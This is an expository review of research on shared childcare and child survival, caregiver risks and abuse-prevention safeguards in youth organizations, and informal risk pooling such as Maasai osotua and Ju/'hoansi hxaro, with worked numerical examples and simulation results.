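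In every study that looked at several relatives, at least one of them had a significant effect. Some of these effects are probably due to chance, because a study that tests six relatives separately at the usual 5% level has about a 26% chance of finding at least one effect even if none of them makes a difference. But chance alone is very unlikely to produce an effect in every study.

Studies of this kind seldom distinguish fathers who died from fathers who left, but the Pimbwe records make this partly possible. Minocher and colleagues found no link between a father's death and his child's survival. But children were about 4 percentage points less likely to live to 19 if the researchers could not establish a parent's identity or whereabouts. That parent was usually a father who had left the village or never lived there. Six-year-olds whose fathers were alive but unmarried were also nearly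 4 cm shorter than those whose parents were married to each other.

Minocher and colleagues think a dead father's relatives often help his child, while nobody feels obliged to help on behalf of an unknown father. They add that neighbors may be less willing to support a child whose living father could do more. These explanations are untested. If they are right, a safety net that works well when a parent dies may work less well when a parent deserts.

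### When more relatives do not help

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Dogon, millet farmers in Mali. In *Cooperation and Competition in a Cliff-Dwelling People*, Strassmann (2011) followed 1,700 children in nine villages and concluded that among the Dogon it "did not take a village to raise a child". Up to age five, children whose mothers were alive had a death rate 77% lower than children of the same age whose mothers were dead. No other relative seemed able to take the mother's place, and children with more married adults in the household were no more likely to survive.

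Among the Dogon, children whose father's mother was alive died at nearly twice the rate of those whose father's mother was dead (95% interval 1.3 to 2.8 times). The mother's mother made no difference to survival, but she often lived elsewhere. Strassmann's explanation is that frail grandmothers ate more than they produced where food was short. The harm seemed to grow with the grandmother's age, which Strassmann estimated from the father's age. The Dogon appear to see old women similarly, because a family usually sends the husband's mother back to her own kin once she is widowed.

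Other children could be a burden as well. In an earlier study of 176 Dogon children, Strassmann found that each additional child under about ten in the extended family raised the odds of a child's death by 26%. Redundancy continually uses resources in families, as it does in offices, and in a poor family this leaves less food for the children.

The Dogon results do not settle whether relatives help protect children who lose a caregiver. The comparison of large and small households covers all children, most of whom had living mothers, but help from relatives matters most to the few whose mothers died. The evidence on fathers is also very weak. Strassmann found no significant effect of losing a father, but the interval runs from about a fifth of the normal death rate to 11 times it, probably because few of the children had lost their fathers.

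### How far to trust the correlations

Researchers can't randomly choose which children lose a grandmother, so almost all the human evidence is correlational. The main danger is confounding, in which a third factor influences both things being compared. Suppose grandmothers have no effect on child survival, and a researcher studies 1,000 children in a healthy village and 1,000 in an unhealthy one. In the healthy village, 10% of the children die and 10% of the grandmothers are dead. In the unhealthy one, 30% of the children die and half of the grandmothers are dead. If the researcher pools the two villages, 17% of the children with living grandmothers die, compared with 27% of the others. Grandmothers appear to prevent over a third of the deaths, but the difference is entirely due to the villages' differing health.

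Wealth, shared genes and infectious disease could all have this effect. In one of the studies that Sear and Mace reviewed, children's risk of death was higher for only one month after their father died, which suggests that the same illness killed both. Strassmann complains that only 6 of the 17 studies behind the claim that traditional farmers were cooperative breeders controlled for wealth.

Sear and Mace accept that they cannot rule out confounding, but they doubt that it explains everything. If the only cause were that some families are healthier than others, having any kind of relative alive should be associated with better survival at every age. But the effects differ between relatives and often appear only at certain ages. Several studies still found effects after controlling for family wealth or for differences between families. The findings on Dogon grandmothers are also hard to explain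 by shared good health, because it would have made the grandmothers look helpful.

A related problem is selection bias. A father who drinks heavily may be more likely both to divorce and to have children who do badly, so researchers may attribute the effects of his drinking to the divorce. Minocher and colleagues partly addressed this by following children as their parents' circumstances changed and adjusting for lasting differences between parents. This method can largely separate the effect of a father's drinking from that of his divorce if he always drank, but not if he started drinking around the time of the divorce.

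### Who looks after children day to day

Survival records show whether a relative made a difference, but not what that person did. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* (Chaudhary, Page and colleagues, 2024) measured care more directly among the Agta of the Philippines and the BaYaka of the Republic of Congo. Everyone in nine camps wore a small radio device for five to nine days, and every two minutes the devices recorded who was within three meters of whom. The study covered 49 children under four.

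Mothers accounted for only 22% of these close contacts among the Agta and 21% among the BaYaka. Siblings and unrelated people in the camp each made up about 30% of the rest. Fathers and grandmothers together contributed less than a third as much as siblings and unrelated people combined. More than half of the time with people other than the mother was with someone under 17, including children as young as four. Chaudhary and colleagues found similar proportions in earlier studies of other hunter-gatherers.

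A child could rely on fewer people than the number nearby suggests. A typical unrelated campmate accounted for less than 2% of a child's time with people other than the mother, while the three most involved together accounted for about 20%. Grandmothers were often unavailable. Only 45% of young Agta children lived in the same camp as one, compared with 66% of BaYaka children, and most Agta grandmothers who lived nearby still had young children of their own.

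The devices also could not show whether someone within three meters was caring for the child or just sitting there, and they did not record who provided food. A six-year-old who minds a toddler for an hour helps the mother but could hardly replace her.

Two members of Tanaka's team, one in each country, followed 40 !Xun and Baka children under five for more than 500 hours in total, noting every 30 seconds who held or nursed them. Mothers in the two groups held their children about equally often, in 16% of the intervals among the !Xun and 17% among the Baka, although anthropologists have often described the !Xun as relying on the mother and the Baka as sharing care widely. Other people held !Xun children in 9% of the intervals and Baka children in 15%. The team thinks others hold Baka children more because Baka mothers do heavier work, such as digging wild yams, that is hard to do with a baby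 on one's back. The data come from one village in each country, and the observations were 19 years apart.

If shared childcare works as insurance, people with fewer reserves should share it more widely. Page, Migliano and colleagues (2023), in *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks*, tested this among the Agta, some of whom move often and own little, while others have settled and accumulated possessions. They expected mothers in mobile camps to pool risk by trading childcare with many distant relatives and unrelated families. They expected smaller networks centered on close family in settled camps, where households could rely more on their own reserves.

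The results gave the idea little support. Mothers in settled camps had about 25 people watching or minding their children, compared with 19 in mobile camps, but about the same number giving more active care, such as feeding or carrying. Distant relatives and unrelated people gave no less care in settled camps. As predicted, grandmothers gave about four times as much active care there, but fathers and brothers, if anything, gave less.

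Page and colleagues give several reasons not to dismiss risk pooling on this evidence. The study included only three mobile camps, with 18 of the 78 children, and the two kinds of camp differed less in stored food than expected. Disease is more common in settled camps, which might be a reason to keep a wide network there. Families may also return childcare with other kinds of help, such as food, which the study did not measure. Or they may take turns, so that one mother can forage while another minds the children, which is useful every day and not only when something has gone wrong.

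### Are humans cooperative breeders?

Part of the dispute over calling humans cooperative breeders is about how to define the term. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that a loose definition covers any species in which non-breeding individuals help raise another's young. Most biologists use a stricter definition, in which the helpers are sexually mature and could have young of their own but do not. Under 5% of mammal species meet it. In communal breeding, by contrast, several mothers with young share the work of raising them.

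Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that neither "cooperative breeders" nor "communal breeders" fits the Agta and BaYaka. About 70% of children's close contact with people other than the mother was with people who were not having children at the time, which fits the loose definition of cooperative breeding. But most of those people were children themselves, and adults of childbearing age who were not having children accounted for only about 5%. People with children of their own made up much of the rest, as in communal breeding.

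There is also a factual disagreement about whether help from kin is typical of humans. Sear and Mace conclude that it is probably universal, though the helpers vary, and they take the widespread effects of relatives on survival as support for the view that human mothers breed cooperatively. Strassmann regards such help as a response to particular circumstances and sees no good evidence that it is typical of the species. The Dogon and the Gambian farmers could both be typical of their own conditions, so more studies of single societies will not easily settle the matter.

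Strassmann also questions whether the helpers benefit. In many animals, helpers seem to gain by raising relatives, but a Dogon girl who carries her baby brother all day may do it because her parents insist. Some Dogon children said that looking after siblings, especially after the birth of twins, had made it impossible to stay in school. Strassmann proposes testing whether parents impose this work against their children's interests. If they do, people who did a lot of it in childhood should have fewer surviving children than those who did little.

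## Does shared care protect a child from a harmful caregiver?

When a mother dies, another relative can sometimes provide the care she would have given. A second caregiver is less obviously useful when the first is dangerous. The second may notice the harm and step in, but is also one more person who could hurt the child.

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that in a given year each of a child's caregivers has a 20% chance of dropping out, and a 1% chance of seriously hurting the child if nobody else is around. Suppose also that caregivers behave independently, and that when they look after the child together, the others prevent nine out of ten such injuries.

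| Caregivers | Everyone drops out | Someone hurts the child, each caring alone | Someone hurts the child, each in sight of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | not possible |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 5.9% | 0.6% |

Each added caregiver cuts the risk of neglect to a fifth of its previous level but raises the risk of injury by about one percentage point if they all work alone. If neglect and injury are equally bad, three caregivers working alone are best, with a combined risk of about 3.8%. If injury is five times as bad as neglect, two are best. When caregivers work in sight of one another and the two harms are equally bad, the best number rises to five and the combined risk falls to about 0.5%.

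The example assumes that a dangerous person will find an opportunity to harm the child, however few hours they spend together. If the risk rose in proportion to the hours each caregiver spent alone with the child, dividing the same hours among more people would not change the total risk. If the danger came mainly from exhausted caregivers losing their tempers, sharing care might even reduce it.

### How dangerous are stepfathers?

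The best-known evidence that some caregivers are more dangerous than others concerns stepparents. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that in several countries stepparents beat very young children to death at more than 100 times the rate of genetic parents. Their evolutionary explanation is that stepparents are on average less devoted and quicker to anger because caring for a stepchild does nothing to pass on the caregiver's genes.

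*Child homicides by stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2019) shows that estimates of the risk from stepfathers depend heavily on how many children live with one, which is harder to count than killings. In England and Wales between 1977 and 1990, genetic fathers killed 247 children under five and stepfathers killed 131. Daly and Wilson first used a survey in which 5% of young children lived with a stepfather, which makes the stepfathers' rate about nine times the genetic fathers' rate. But that 5% included genetic fathers who had married the mother after the birth. Daly and Wilson later put the true share below 1%, which raises the ratio to at least 52, and to at least 87 for beatings alone.

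Nobes and colleagues repeated the British study with killings from 2000 to 2015 and better surveys. Genetic fathers killed 176 children under five and stepfathers killed 50, but only about 1.8% of young children in two-parent families in the surveys lived with a stepfather, so the risk from stepfathers was about 16 times as high. Earlier studies in the United States and Canada had found ratios of roughly nine and at least ten for children of this age.

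Nobes and colleagues think 16 is still too high. The police sometimes recorded a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere and hardly knew the child, whereas the surveys counted only men who lived with the child. When the team counted only killers who lived with the child, the ratio fell to 11. Stepfathers also tend to be younger than genetic fathers, and young fathers of both kinds are more likely to kill. Adjusting for age lowered the ratio to about 6, with a 95% interval from 3 to 12. This estimate is based on only 11 killings by live-in stepfathers.

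The team found no extra risk from live-in stepfathers to children aged five and over. They count this against the evolutionary explanation, since a stepfather is unrelated to his stepchild at any age. But the comparison includes only 27 deaths, and the data are compatible with a risk more than three times as high.

Daly replied in *“Cinderella Effects” in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large* (2022), accusing Nobes's team of factual errors and of misrepresenting earlier research. Nobes stood by the criticism in *Daly and colleagues have overestimated the magnitude of the “Cinderella effect”* (2023). They disagree about the size of the difference and its cause. Even the lowest of these estimates for young children is large, but the homicide records allowed an adjustment only for the father's age, not for his mental health or whether he had been abused himself. Such factors could explain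 some of the remaining sixfold difference.

A high relative risk does little to help vet caregivers when the event is this rare. In the US study, stepfathers killed about 60 young stepchildren per million, while genetic fathers killed 7 young children per million. A mother who turned away every stepfather would almost always reject a man who would never have killed her child, and she would lose whatever help he could give. Genetic fathers also committed 78% of the recent British killings of young children by fathers or stepfathers.

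### Fathers as guards

A man who does little childcare may still be hard to replace if he protects his children from other men. Sear and Mace describe Hurtado and Hill's comparison of two South American hunter-gatherer groups, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. Hiwi children grew up in nuclear families with fathers who fed and looked after them. Ache marriages were unstable, fathers did little childcare, and hunters shared their meat widely. Losing a father made Ache children significantly more likely to die but had no such effect on Hiwi children, the opposite of what we would expect if fathers mattered mainly as providers.

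Sear and Mace suggest that Ache fathers may have mattered because they protected their children from other men, since the killing of orphans was "not uncommon" there. Shared meat could help replace the food a father had provided, but it could not stop a man who wanted to kill the child. Some of the men who shared their meat may themselves have been a threat to the child. The comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers only two societies, which differed in many other ways.

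Three other studies that Sear and Mace cite found that children were more likely to die after their mothers divorced or remarried. These studies often cannot separate the loss of the father from the arrival of a stepfather. The mother may also have left without the child, or the divorce may have been violent.

In *Relatedness, Co-residence, and Shared Fatherhood among Ache Foragers of Paraguay*, Ellsworth, Bailey and colleagues (2014) studied partible paternity among the Ache, a custom in which people regard several men as having contributed to the conception of one child. According to *Co-father relationships among the Suruí (Paiter) of Brazil*, children with two fathers had the best survival prospects among the Ache and the Barí, another South American people. The paper attributes this to the second father's investment in the child. He might also have helped guard the child, though that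 is an inference, and women who could attract the support of two men may have had other advantages.

### How mothers decide who may hold a baby

A mother can reduce the danger by choosing who holds her baby. In Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, Hrdy notes that in every primate species others want to care for babies, and that the mother's possessiveness determines whether they can. In about half of the roughly 300 species, only mothers care for their infants. Wild chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan mothers refuse to let others hold the baby and stay in physical contact with it almost constantly for its first six months.

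Mothers of other species are more tolerant of others taking their infants. According to Hrdy, this tolerance tends to evolve where females stay in the group they were born in, so that a mother has close female relatives nearby, and where the ranking among females is fairly relaxed. A Hanuman langur mother in India, for example, will let a close relative take her infant while she looks for food. Relaxed ranking probably matters partly because a low-ranking mother may be unable to take her baby back from a dominant female.

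Relatives are not always safe either. Hrdy reports that some dominant meerkats and marmosets kill their own daughters' young. In Natural History, Hrdy adds that in wild dogs, wolves, hyenas and several other species, a dominant female is likely to bite a helper's babies to death. Adults share care in all these species, so shared care does not require every adult to be harmless. Mothers who take the risk can save energy, stay better fed and often reproduce again sooner.

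A mother vets helpers when she chooses who may care for her baby. If she stays within sight, she has a second safeguard, because she can see how the helper treats the baby and take it back. This extends Hrdy's account, which is mainly about whom mothers admit, but research on human offenders supports the idea that being nearby matters. In *Prevention Nearby*, Leclerc, Smallbone and Wortley (2015) analyzed crimes by adults imprisoned in Queensland, Australia, for sexually abusing children. When someone who could have intervened was present, the abuse was shorter and the risk of penetration was 86% lower, after adjustment for the victim and the situation.

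The Queensland data include only abuse that took place, so they cannot show how often another person's presence prevented it altogether. The effect on severity may also be smaller than they suggest, because an offender who planned something worse may have waited for a more isolated moment.

### Screening in youth organizations

Scout troops and sports clubs look after children whose parents are usually elsewhere, so they need their own precautions. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Within Youth-serving Organizations* (Saul and Audage, 2007), written for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, recommends screening, rules on how adults and children interact, monitoring, safe buildings, procedures for responding to concerns, and training.

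Australia has taken a similar approach. In *Making institutions child safe*, the Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse proposed Child Safe Standards and ways for regulators to enforce them better. *Royal Commission identifies what makes institutions child safe* lists the elements of a safe institution, which include suitable staff, child-focused handling of complaints, and physical and online spaces that minimize the opportunity for abuse.

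Screening includes a written application, an interview, references and a criminal background check. Saul and Audage warn that background checks will miss most sexual offenders "because most have not been caught". The Royal Commission similarly warned in *Working with Children Checks* (2015) that Australia's compulsory checks detect only people already known to the authorities. It also found that relying too heavily on the checks could endanger children by making parents and organizations complacent. The Commission had too little research to judge how effective the checks were overall, but it believed they helped.

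Abel and colleagues (2012), in a study summarized in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Preventing Child Maltreatment in Youth Serving Organizations* (2026), report that criminal background checks identify fewer than 1% of applicants as having a history of sexual offenses. That is a share of all applicants, most of whom have never abused anyone, so it does not measure how many offenders the checks catch. If 1% of applicants were abusers and the checks flagged half of them, they would still flag only 0.5% of applicants.

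Better screening tests may be possible. Abel and colleagues (2019) tested a questionnaire-based screen on over 19,000 people. It identified 77% of the men who posed a sexual risk to children and cleared 97.8% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 male applicants posed a risk, a test this accurate would catch about 15 of them, miss about 5 and wrongly flag about 22 other men.

### Rules against being alone with a child

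Having a second adult present is a safeguard that does not depend on knowing who is dangerous. Saul and Audage recommend at least two adults whenever possible. They say organizations can make this compulsory or require it only for risky activities, such as overnight trips. Programs that depend on one-to-one contact, such as mentoring, can use other safeguards instead. *Preventing and Responding to Child Sexual Abuse in Youth-Serving Organizations* (McKeen, Ingram and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the CDC guide, recommends a "rule of three" to prevent one-to-one situations. It also recommends that all contact be "observable and interruptible", which calls for windows in doors, locked storerooms and clear lines of sight.

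Case files suggest that isolating a child helps abusers. Mackinem and Laufersweiler-Dwyer (2024) studied 48 cases in which leaders of the Boy Scouts of America had molested scouts. The conditions that helped the abusers included legitimate reasons to be alone with a boy and to take him away from protective adults. Winters and Jeglic (2024) found that the most common grooming behaviors in the Boy Scouts' files were gaining access to a child and isolating him. Neither study can show how much a two-adult rule would have helped, because the files cover only suspected or known abusers, and many harmless leaders may also have spent time alone with boys.

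A badly designed safety rule can replace one danger with another. Saul and Audage give the example of a club that keeps adults out of locker rooms to prevent abuse, which leaves children unsupervised with one another. They suggest requiring more than one adult to be present instead. They also warn against too much distance between adults and children. A lonely child may be more vulnerable to an abuser's attention, so a close relationship with a caring adult can protect the child. But closeness also gives a dangerous adult an opportunity to abuse the child.

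### Monitoring and reporting

McKeen and colleagues recommend phone-free active supervision and random visits to activities. They advise organizations not to rely on cameras for prevention, because a recording helps establish what happened but does not replace an adult who can see and interrupt.

Noticing a problem is not enough to protect a child. Brown, Zammit and King (2022) examined 43 cases in which the authorities had barred someone in England or Wales from working with children because of sexual abuse in an institution. In 79% of them, people at the institution had some awareness of a problem before the formal report, often through gossip or worries about the person's professionalism, but prompt action was unusual. The 79% may not apply to abuse in general, because these abusers had all been discovered, and those who aroused less suspicion may still be working.

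Training may make staff more willing to act. Rheingold and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 352 childcare professionals to a short course or a waiting list. The course improved knowledge, attitudes and preventive behavior. But the participants reported their own behavior, and the experiment did not measure whether fewer children suffered abuse.

The person who receives a report may be the abuser or a friend of the abuser, so Saul and Audage recommend a back-up reporting line for incidents that involve that person. This precaution matters because people with authority seem able to do more harm. Palmer, Cheung and Lum (2024) analyzed 85 episodes of abuse linked to Boys and Girls Clubs in the United States. Club leaders abused 1.9 more children per episode than junior staff did, after statistical adjustment. Abusers who were also involved with other local youth organizations continued the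 abuse 3.3 years longer than those who were not.

If the head of a club is the abuser, a second reporting line inside the club may lead to someone who works for the abuser. A route to the police or a child protection agency avoids this. The Boy Scouts' files show that a weak reporting system helped abusers, but there is little direct evidence on how well outside routes work. Finch and colleagues (2021) mapped research on abuse in institutions and found gaps in the evidence on disclosure and on how organizations respond.

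*Child Sexual Abuse and Boundary Violating Behaviors in Youth Serving Organizations* (Assini-Meytin, McPhail and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether all these layers work together. It reports a survey of about 3,200 Americans aged 18 to 22 and as many aged 32 to 36. Among those who had been sexually abused in a youth organization, 44.5% of the older group but only 29.1% of the younger group had been abused in one of six large organizations, including the Boy Scouts and the YMCA. The researchers suggest that prevention in these six may be working.

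These figures are shares of survivors, though, so they can fall even if the organizations become no safer. If abuse in the six organizations stayed at 40 cases while abuse elsewhere rose from 50 to 97, the six organizations' share would fall from 44% to 29%. The share would also fall if fewer children joined these organizations.

### Matching the backstop to the harm

Spare caregivers protect a child well when another caregiver fails to provide care, if they can provide it themselves and have some reason to. They do not need to watch anyone or have power over the person who failed. An aunt who lives an hour away can take in an orphan, but she is unlikely to notice that a child's father is violent.

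A spare caregiver helps against harmful acts only when close enough to interrupt them, or after someone outside the abuser's control has removed the abuser. How helpers divide their time may matter more than how many there are. Five relatives who each take the child home for a day create five opportunities for unobserved harm, far more than if they all worked together in a yard.

Safeguards against harmful acts by caregivers can make it more likely that children go without care. Suppose a club has three leaders, each with a 20% chance of being unavailable on a given evening. The club would have to cancel 0.8% of its evenings if it required one leader and 10.4% if it required two. Under the two-leader rule, it would need five leaders to get back below 1%. A club short of volunteers will be tempted to go ahead with one adult, and a dangerous leader could wait for such an evening or arrange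 one.

The second adult must also be willing to challenge the first. A junior volunteer who admires the club's founder may explain away what they see, and two abusers who know each other can cover for one another. Pairing adults at random and changing the pairs often would make both problems less likely, but children would have less time to get to know the adults who look after them.

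## How do people insure each other without formal insurance?

People in many societies pool risk to protect each other against rare, ruinous losses. Savings are better suited to small, frequent ones. Cronk, Aktipis and colleagues (2019) describe risk pooling in *Common knowledge promotes risk pooling in an experimental economic game* as accepting many small, manageable losses in exchange for protection against a catastrophe. A commercial insurer offers the same trade, but it needs records of how often each kind of loss happens before it can set prices. Friends and relatives don't need such records, and one friendship can cover many misfortunes that nobody listed in advance. The help needed also varies, since a child whose caregiver dies needs another person's time, while a family whose cattle die of disease needs cattle, or something else to live on until the herd recovers.

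### Osotua and esile

The Maasai, who herd cattle in Kenya and Tanzania, pool risk through partnerships they call osotua, which literally means "umbilical cord". Each partnership joins two people, and most people have several.

According to Cronk and colleagues, the path to an osotua partnership begins in childhood, when Maasai parents encourage their children to form friendships in which they share food and small gifts. Adults who might become partners get to know each other over years, in something like a courtship, and may eventually give each other livestock. Once they trust each other, they can agree to become partners. People often look for a partner whose risks differ from their own. For example, the lowlands are prone to drought, while the highlands are wetter but have more disease.

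A partner may ask for help only when in genuine need, and only for as much as they need. The other partner gives only when asked, but must then give if they can do so without falling into need themselves. The gift is usually livestock, though it can be almost any good or service. It creates no debt, and the Maasai consider it wrong even to use the verb "to pay" about it. If one partner is always the unlucky one, help may go in one direction for life. The bond, which one Maasai described as "heavy", doesn't weaken when years pass without a request, and the partners' children are supposed to continue it after their parents die.

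Researchers call such gifts need-based transfers because the giver considers whether the receiver is in need, not whether they can repay.

The Maasai also lend livestock under different rules, which they call esile, or debt. A herder typically asks for esile when short of something specific, such as an animal of the right color for a ceremony, but not in serious need. The borrower must repay with an animal worth at least as much. A lender who gives up on a debt may from then on call the borrower *Pasile*, "one whose debt I have forgiven", which is a mild rebuke. The Samburu, a related people in northern Kenya, avoid esile with their brothers, in-laws and osotua partners because they could hardly argue with such people over an unpaid debt.

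Cronk and Aktipis (2016), in *What are "Need-Based Transfers"?*, think that reciprocal exchange and need-based help coexist because some needs are predictable and others are not. They found this division among ranchers in Arizona and New Mexico. Every ranch needs extra hands to brand cattle, so neighbors trade days of work and soon drop anyone who fails to return the favor. But when a rancher is badly injured, the neighbors help without keeping accounts.

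### Hxaro

The Ju/'hoansi of Botswana and Namibia lived mainly by hunting and gathering until the late 1970s. In a system called hxaro, partners regularly exchanged small gifts such as beads, arrows and clothing. The gifts showed that the relationship was still active, but the protection came mainly from the relationship itself, which gave each partner a place to go in hard times.

The anthropologist Polly Wiessner began recording these partnerships in the 1970s. *A 44-y perspective on the influence of cash on Ju/'hoansi Bushman networks* (Wiessner and Huang, 2022) reports that in 1974 the average adult had 15 partners, all blood relatives, who lived 2 to 200 km away. People spent 4.4 months of the year living with partners and had received 69% of their possessions as hxaro gifts. When food ran short, families dispersed to their partners' camps, where they could hunt and gather on the hosts'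 land and help feed everyone.

Hxaro partners usually returned gifts after a delay, without matching them in quantity or quality. They knew that some partnerships would prove more useful than others, and sometimes kept the less useful ones going for the sake of the next generation since, as one person told Wiessner, "useless people often have good children".

Osotua and hxaro differ mainly in what happens between emergencies. Osotua partners may go years without giving each other anything, while hxaro partners kept up a steady flow of gifts. Hxaro therefore took more effort to maintain, but the way it worked suggests that a partner who stopped sending gifts gave some warning that help might not come.

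### Two herds

A small example, using rules from researchers' simulations, shows how osotua can save both partners. A household needs 64 cattle to support itself, and a herd drops out if it stays below that number for two years in a row. Herds grow by 3.4% a year.

A lowlander and a highlander each have 80 cattle. Disease kills 30% of the lowlander's herd, leaving 56. Growing at 3.4% a year, the herd would take four years to get back to 64, which is too long for the lowlander to keep herding without help. The lowlander asks for eight cattle. The highlander can spare up to 16 and gives all eight, which leaves the highlander with 72 and the lowlander with 64.

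Six years later, the highlander's herd has grown to 88 and the lowlander's to 78. The highlander then loses 40%, leaving 53, and asks for 11. The lowlander can spare 14 and gives the 11, so both households survive.

If the highlander had refused the first request, they would have had 98 cattle before the second disaster and 59 after it. That would still have been five short, and a year's growth would have added only two. Without the highlander's eight cattle, the lowlander would no longer have been there to ask for help.

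Under esile, the lowlander would have owed eight cattle. Repaying them as fast as possible without dropping below 64 would have meant giving up about two a year for four years. The herd would have stayed at the bare minimum throughout, and almost any loss would have put it back in danger.

Neither rule would have helped if one drought had killed 30% of both herds in the same year. Each household would have had 56 cattle, eight fewer than it needed, so neither could have spared any for the other.

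### What the simulations found

Researchers have simulated this kind of example thousands of times with random growth and losses. In the first such model, by Aktipis, Cronk and de Aguiar (2011), herders lived in pairs. According to *Need-Based Transfers Enhance Resilience to Shocks* (Campennì, Cronk and Aktipis, 2021), herders who asked when in need and gave when able survived longer than those who never gave or received anything. They also survived longer than herders who asked as often, and for as much on average, but without regard to need. Herders who gave away the same average share of the herd when asked as the need-based herders did also survived less long. So the benefit depended on giving cattle at the right time.

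A second model, by Aktipis and colleagues (2016), compared need-based giving with lending. Cronk and colleagues give the share of herders who survived 50 simulated years:

| Herder's own rule | Partner gives by need | Partner lends |
|---|---|---|
| Gives by need | 30% | 23% |
| Lends | 29.5% | 25% |

Two herders who give by need do best, but 70% of them still fail, only five percentage points fewer than with two lenders. A real herder who fell below the minimum might get by with farming or hunting. A herder who gives by need to a partner who only lends does worst, while that partner does nearly as well as anyone.

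These figures also show how much a herder has to trust a partner before giving by need makes sense. If *p* is the chance that the partner will give by need too, then it pays to do so when:

30*p* + 23(1 − *p*) > 29.5*p* + 25(1 − *p*)

This is true only when *p* is above 0.8. A herder who was 70% sure of a partner would be slightly safer lending. That may help explain why the Maasai spend years getting to know a partner before they agree to osotua, although the simulation did not include this period.

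Since both sides need to follow the same rule, Cronk and colleagues tested whether describing it would help people coordinate. They had 198 students play a game in anonymous pairs, in which each player managed a stock that grew and shrank partly at random. Players who had first read a short text about osotua, or about ranchers who shared hay, granted more requests, gave more, and cared less about whether they had been repaid. The effects were moderate, around half a standard deviation. But these players survived no longer than the others, perhaps because the game was too easy. More than half of each group lasted to the end.

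Real herders have more than one partner, so Campennì and colleagues simulated networks of 30 to 100 households over 100 years. They varied the pattern of connections and the chance that a loss would hit every household at once, and ran each of 528 combinations 10,000 times. A herder in need asked their wealthiest partner for help. Lenders cut off anyone who had not repaid within five years.

Need-based giving did at least as well as lending in all but one combination, and the difference there was not statistically significant. But the gap was often small. With 30 households and a 10% chance that a loss would be shared, a random need-based run beat a random lending run about 55% of the time, counting ties as half. With 100 households, it did so 52% of the time. Campennì and colleagues attribute the advantage to lenders cutting off defaulters, some of whom could have helped them later.

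Larger networks survived better under both rules. In an earlier model, *Need-based transfers on a network* (Hao, Armbruster and colleagues, 2015) found that extra members helped only if herders asked their wealthiest partner. If they asked a partner at random, having more connections helped but having more members did not.

Small networks also did better if they contained tightly connected groups with few links between them, which can keep a disaster from harming everyone. But households in those networks also had more partners on average, which may instead explain why they did better. *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation* (Plana, Pérez and Abeliuk, 2023) found that similar groups could emerge in a model of hunters sharing food. Nobody has mapped enough real osotua networks to know whether they contain such groups.

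### When everyone is in need at once

A correlated shock hits many members of a network at once. In simulations by Campennì and colleagues, survival fell as these shocks became more likely, and the choice between giving and lending mattered less. When more than about 70% of losses hit everyone at once, giving and lending did equally badly, because members can't help each other when nobody has anything to give.

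The Maasai lived through a disaster like this in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They call it *Emutai*, roughly "the wiping out". Over 19 years, drought and epidemics struck people and livestock, social relations broke down, and Maasai groups went to war with one another.

The Ik of northern Uganda suffered a severe famine in the mid-1960s. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who was there, saw relatives snatching food from each other and concluded that the Ik had a culture of selfishness. Townsend, Aktipis and Cronk (2021) argue in Anthropology News that Turnbull mistook the effects of starvation for culture. When Townsend lived among the Ik about 50 years later, they shared food routinely, and in experiments they gave about as much to strangers as people in other societies do. The Maasai also revived osotua after Emutai, another disaster in which sharing had been of little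 use.

People can protect themselves against local disasters by having partners far away. *Distinguishing Intergroup and Long-Distance Relationships* notes that two people's shortages are generally less correlated the farther apart they are. Incomes can vary between places even in somewhat richer countries. In Thailand, for example, farmers' incomes in one area can swing substantially compared with those elsewhere in the country, according to the economist Robert Townsend's *Consumption Insurance* (1995).

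One distant partner can be worth more than many close ones. Suppose a drought ruins every herd in the lowlands in 6% of years, and in other years each lowland herd has a 4% chance of catching a disease that its neighbors escape. A lowlander is then in need in about 10% of years. Three lowland partners can almost always help after disease but never in a drought, so the lowlander still goes without help in 6% of years. A hundred would do no better. If one of the three were instead a highlander, who is in need in 10% of years regardless of what happens in the lowlands, the figure would fall to 0.6%.

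The 6% is a floor like the one that shared causes set in the beta-factor model. The example also assumes that the highlander has enough to give. In a drought, every lowlander with a highland partner will ask for help at the same time, so highlanders with several lowland partners may have to turn some away.

*Node Survival in Networks under Correlated Attacks* (Hao, Armbruster and Hütt, 2015) simulated informal insurance among 100 herders, each with four partners on average, through about 500 disasters over 50 years. Having partners raised survival by more than half. Networks with more long-distance ties did better under every pattern of disaster, with the largest gains when disasters clustered in both place and time, as droughts do.

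In that model, more herds survived overall when disasters clustered by place but not by time. Survival improved only because the losses fell on fewer people: the same households were hit repeatedly, and later disasters often struck land where no herds were left.

When a shock such as a national recession hurts people almost everywhere, a partner in another district may be no better off. Distant ties also take effort to maintain, as the months the Ju/'hoansi spent with their partners suggest.

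### Seven design principles

Cronk and Aktipis reviewed risk-pooling systems from around the world and identified seven principles that successful ones tend to follow. *In Case of Apocalypse, Follow These 7 Steps* gives only brief reasons for them, so parts of the right-hand column are inferences from the fieldwork and models.

| Principle | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The pool covers unexpected needs only | People who use it for costs they could have planned for |
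| Receivers have no obligation to repay | Debts that keep people poor, and the loss of partners who can't repay |
| Givers meet their own needs first | A helper who goes under along with the person in need |
| Members agree on what counts as need | Disputes and exaggerated claims |
| Wealth is visible | False requests and false excuses |
| People can choose their partners | Being stuck with someone dishonest or reckless |
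| The network is large enough for the risk | A disaster that hits every member at once |

The sixth principle is a form of vetting, so people who pool risk still have to judge one another. That judgment is especially important in osotua because the bond is supposed to last forever. But the partners' children inherit the bond without having chosen one another, so vetting covers only the first generation.

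The third principle limits the loss when vetting fails. In the two-herd example, a lowlander who lied about being in need could have taken at most 16 of the highlander's 80 cattle, because the highlander had no duty to go below 64. A false request could still leave the highlander without a reserve for the next disaster.

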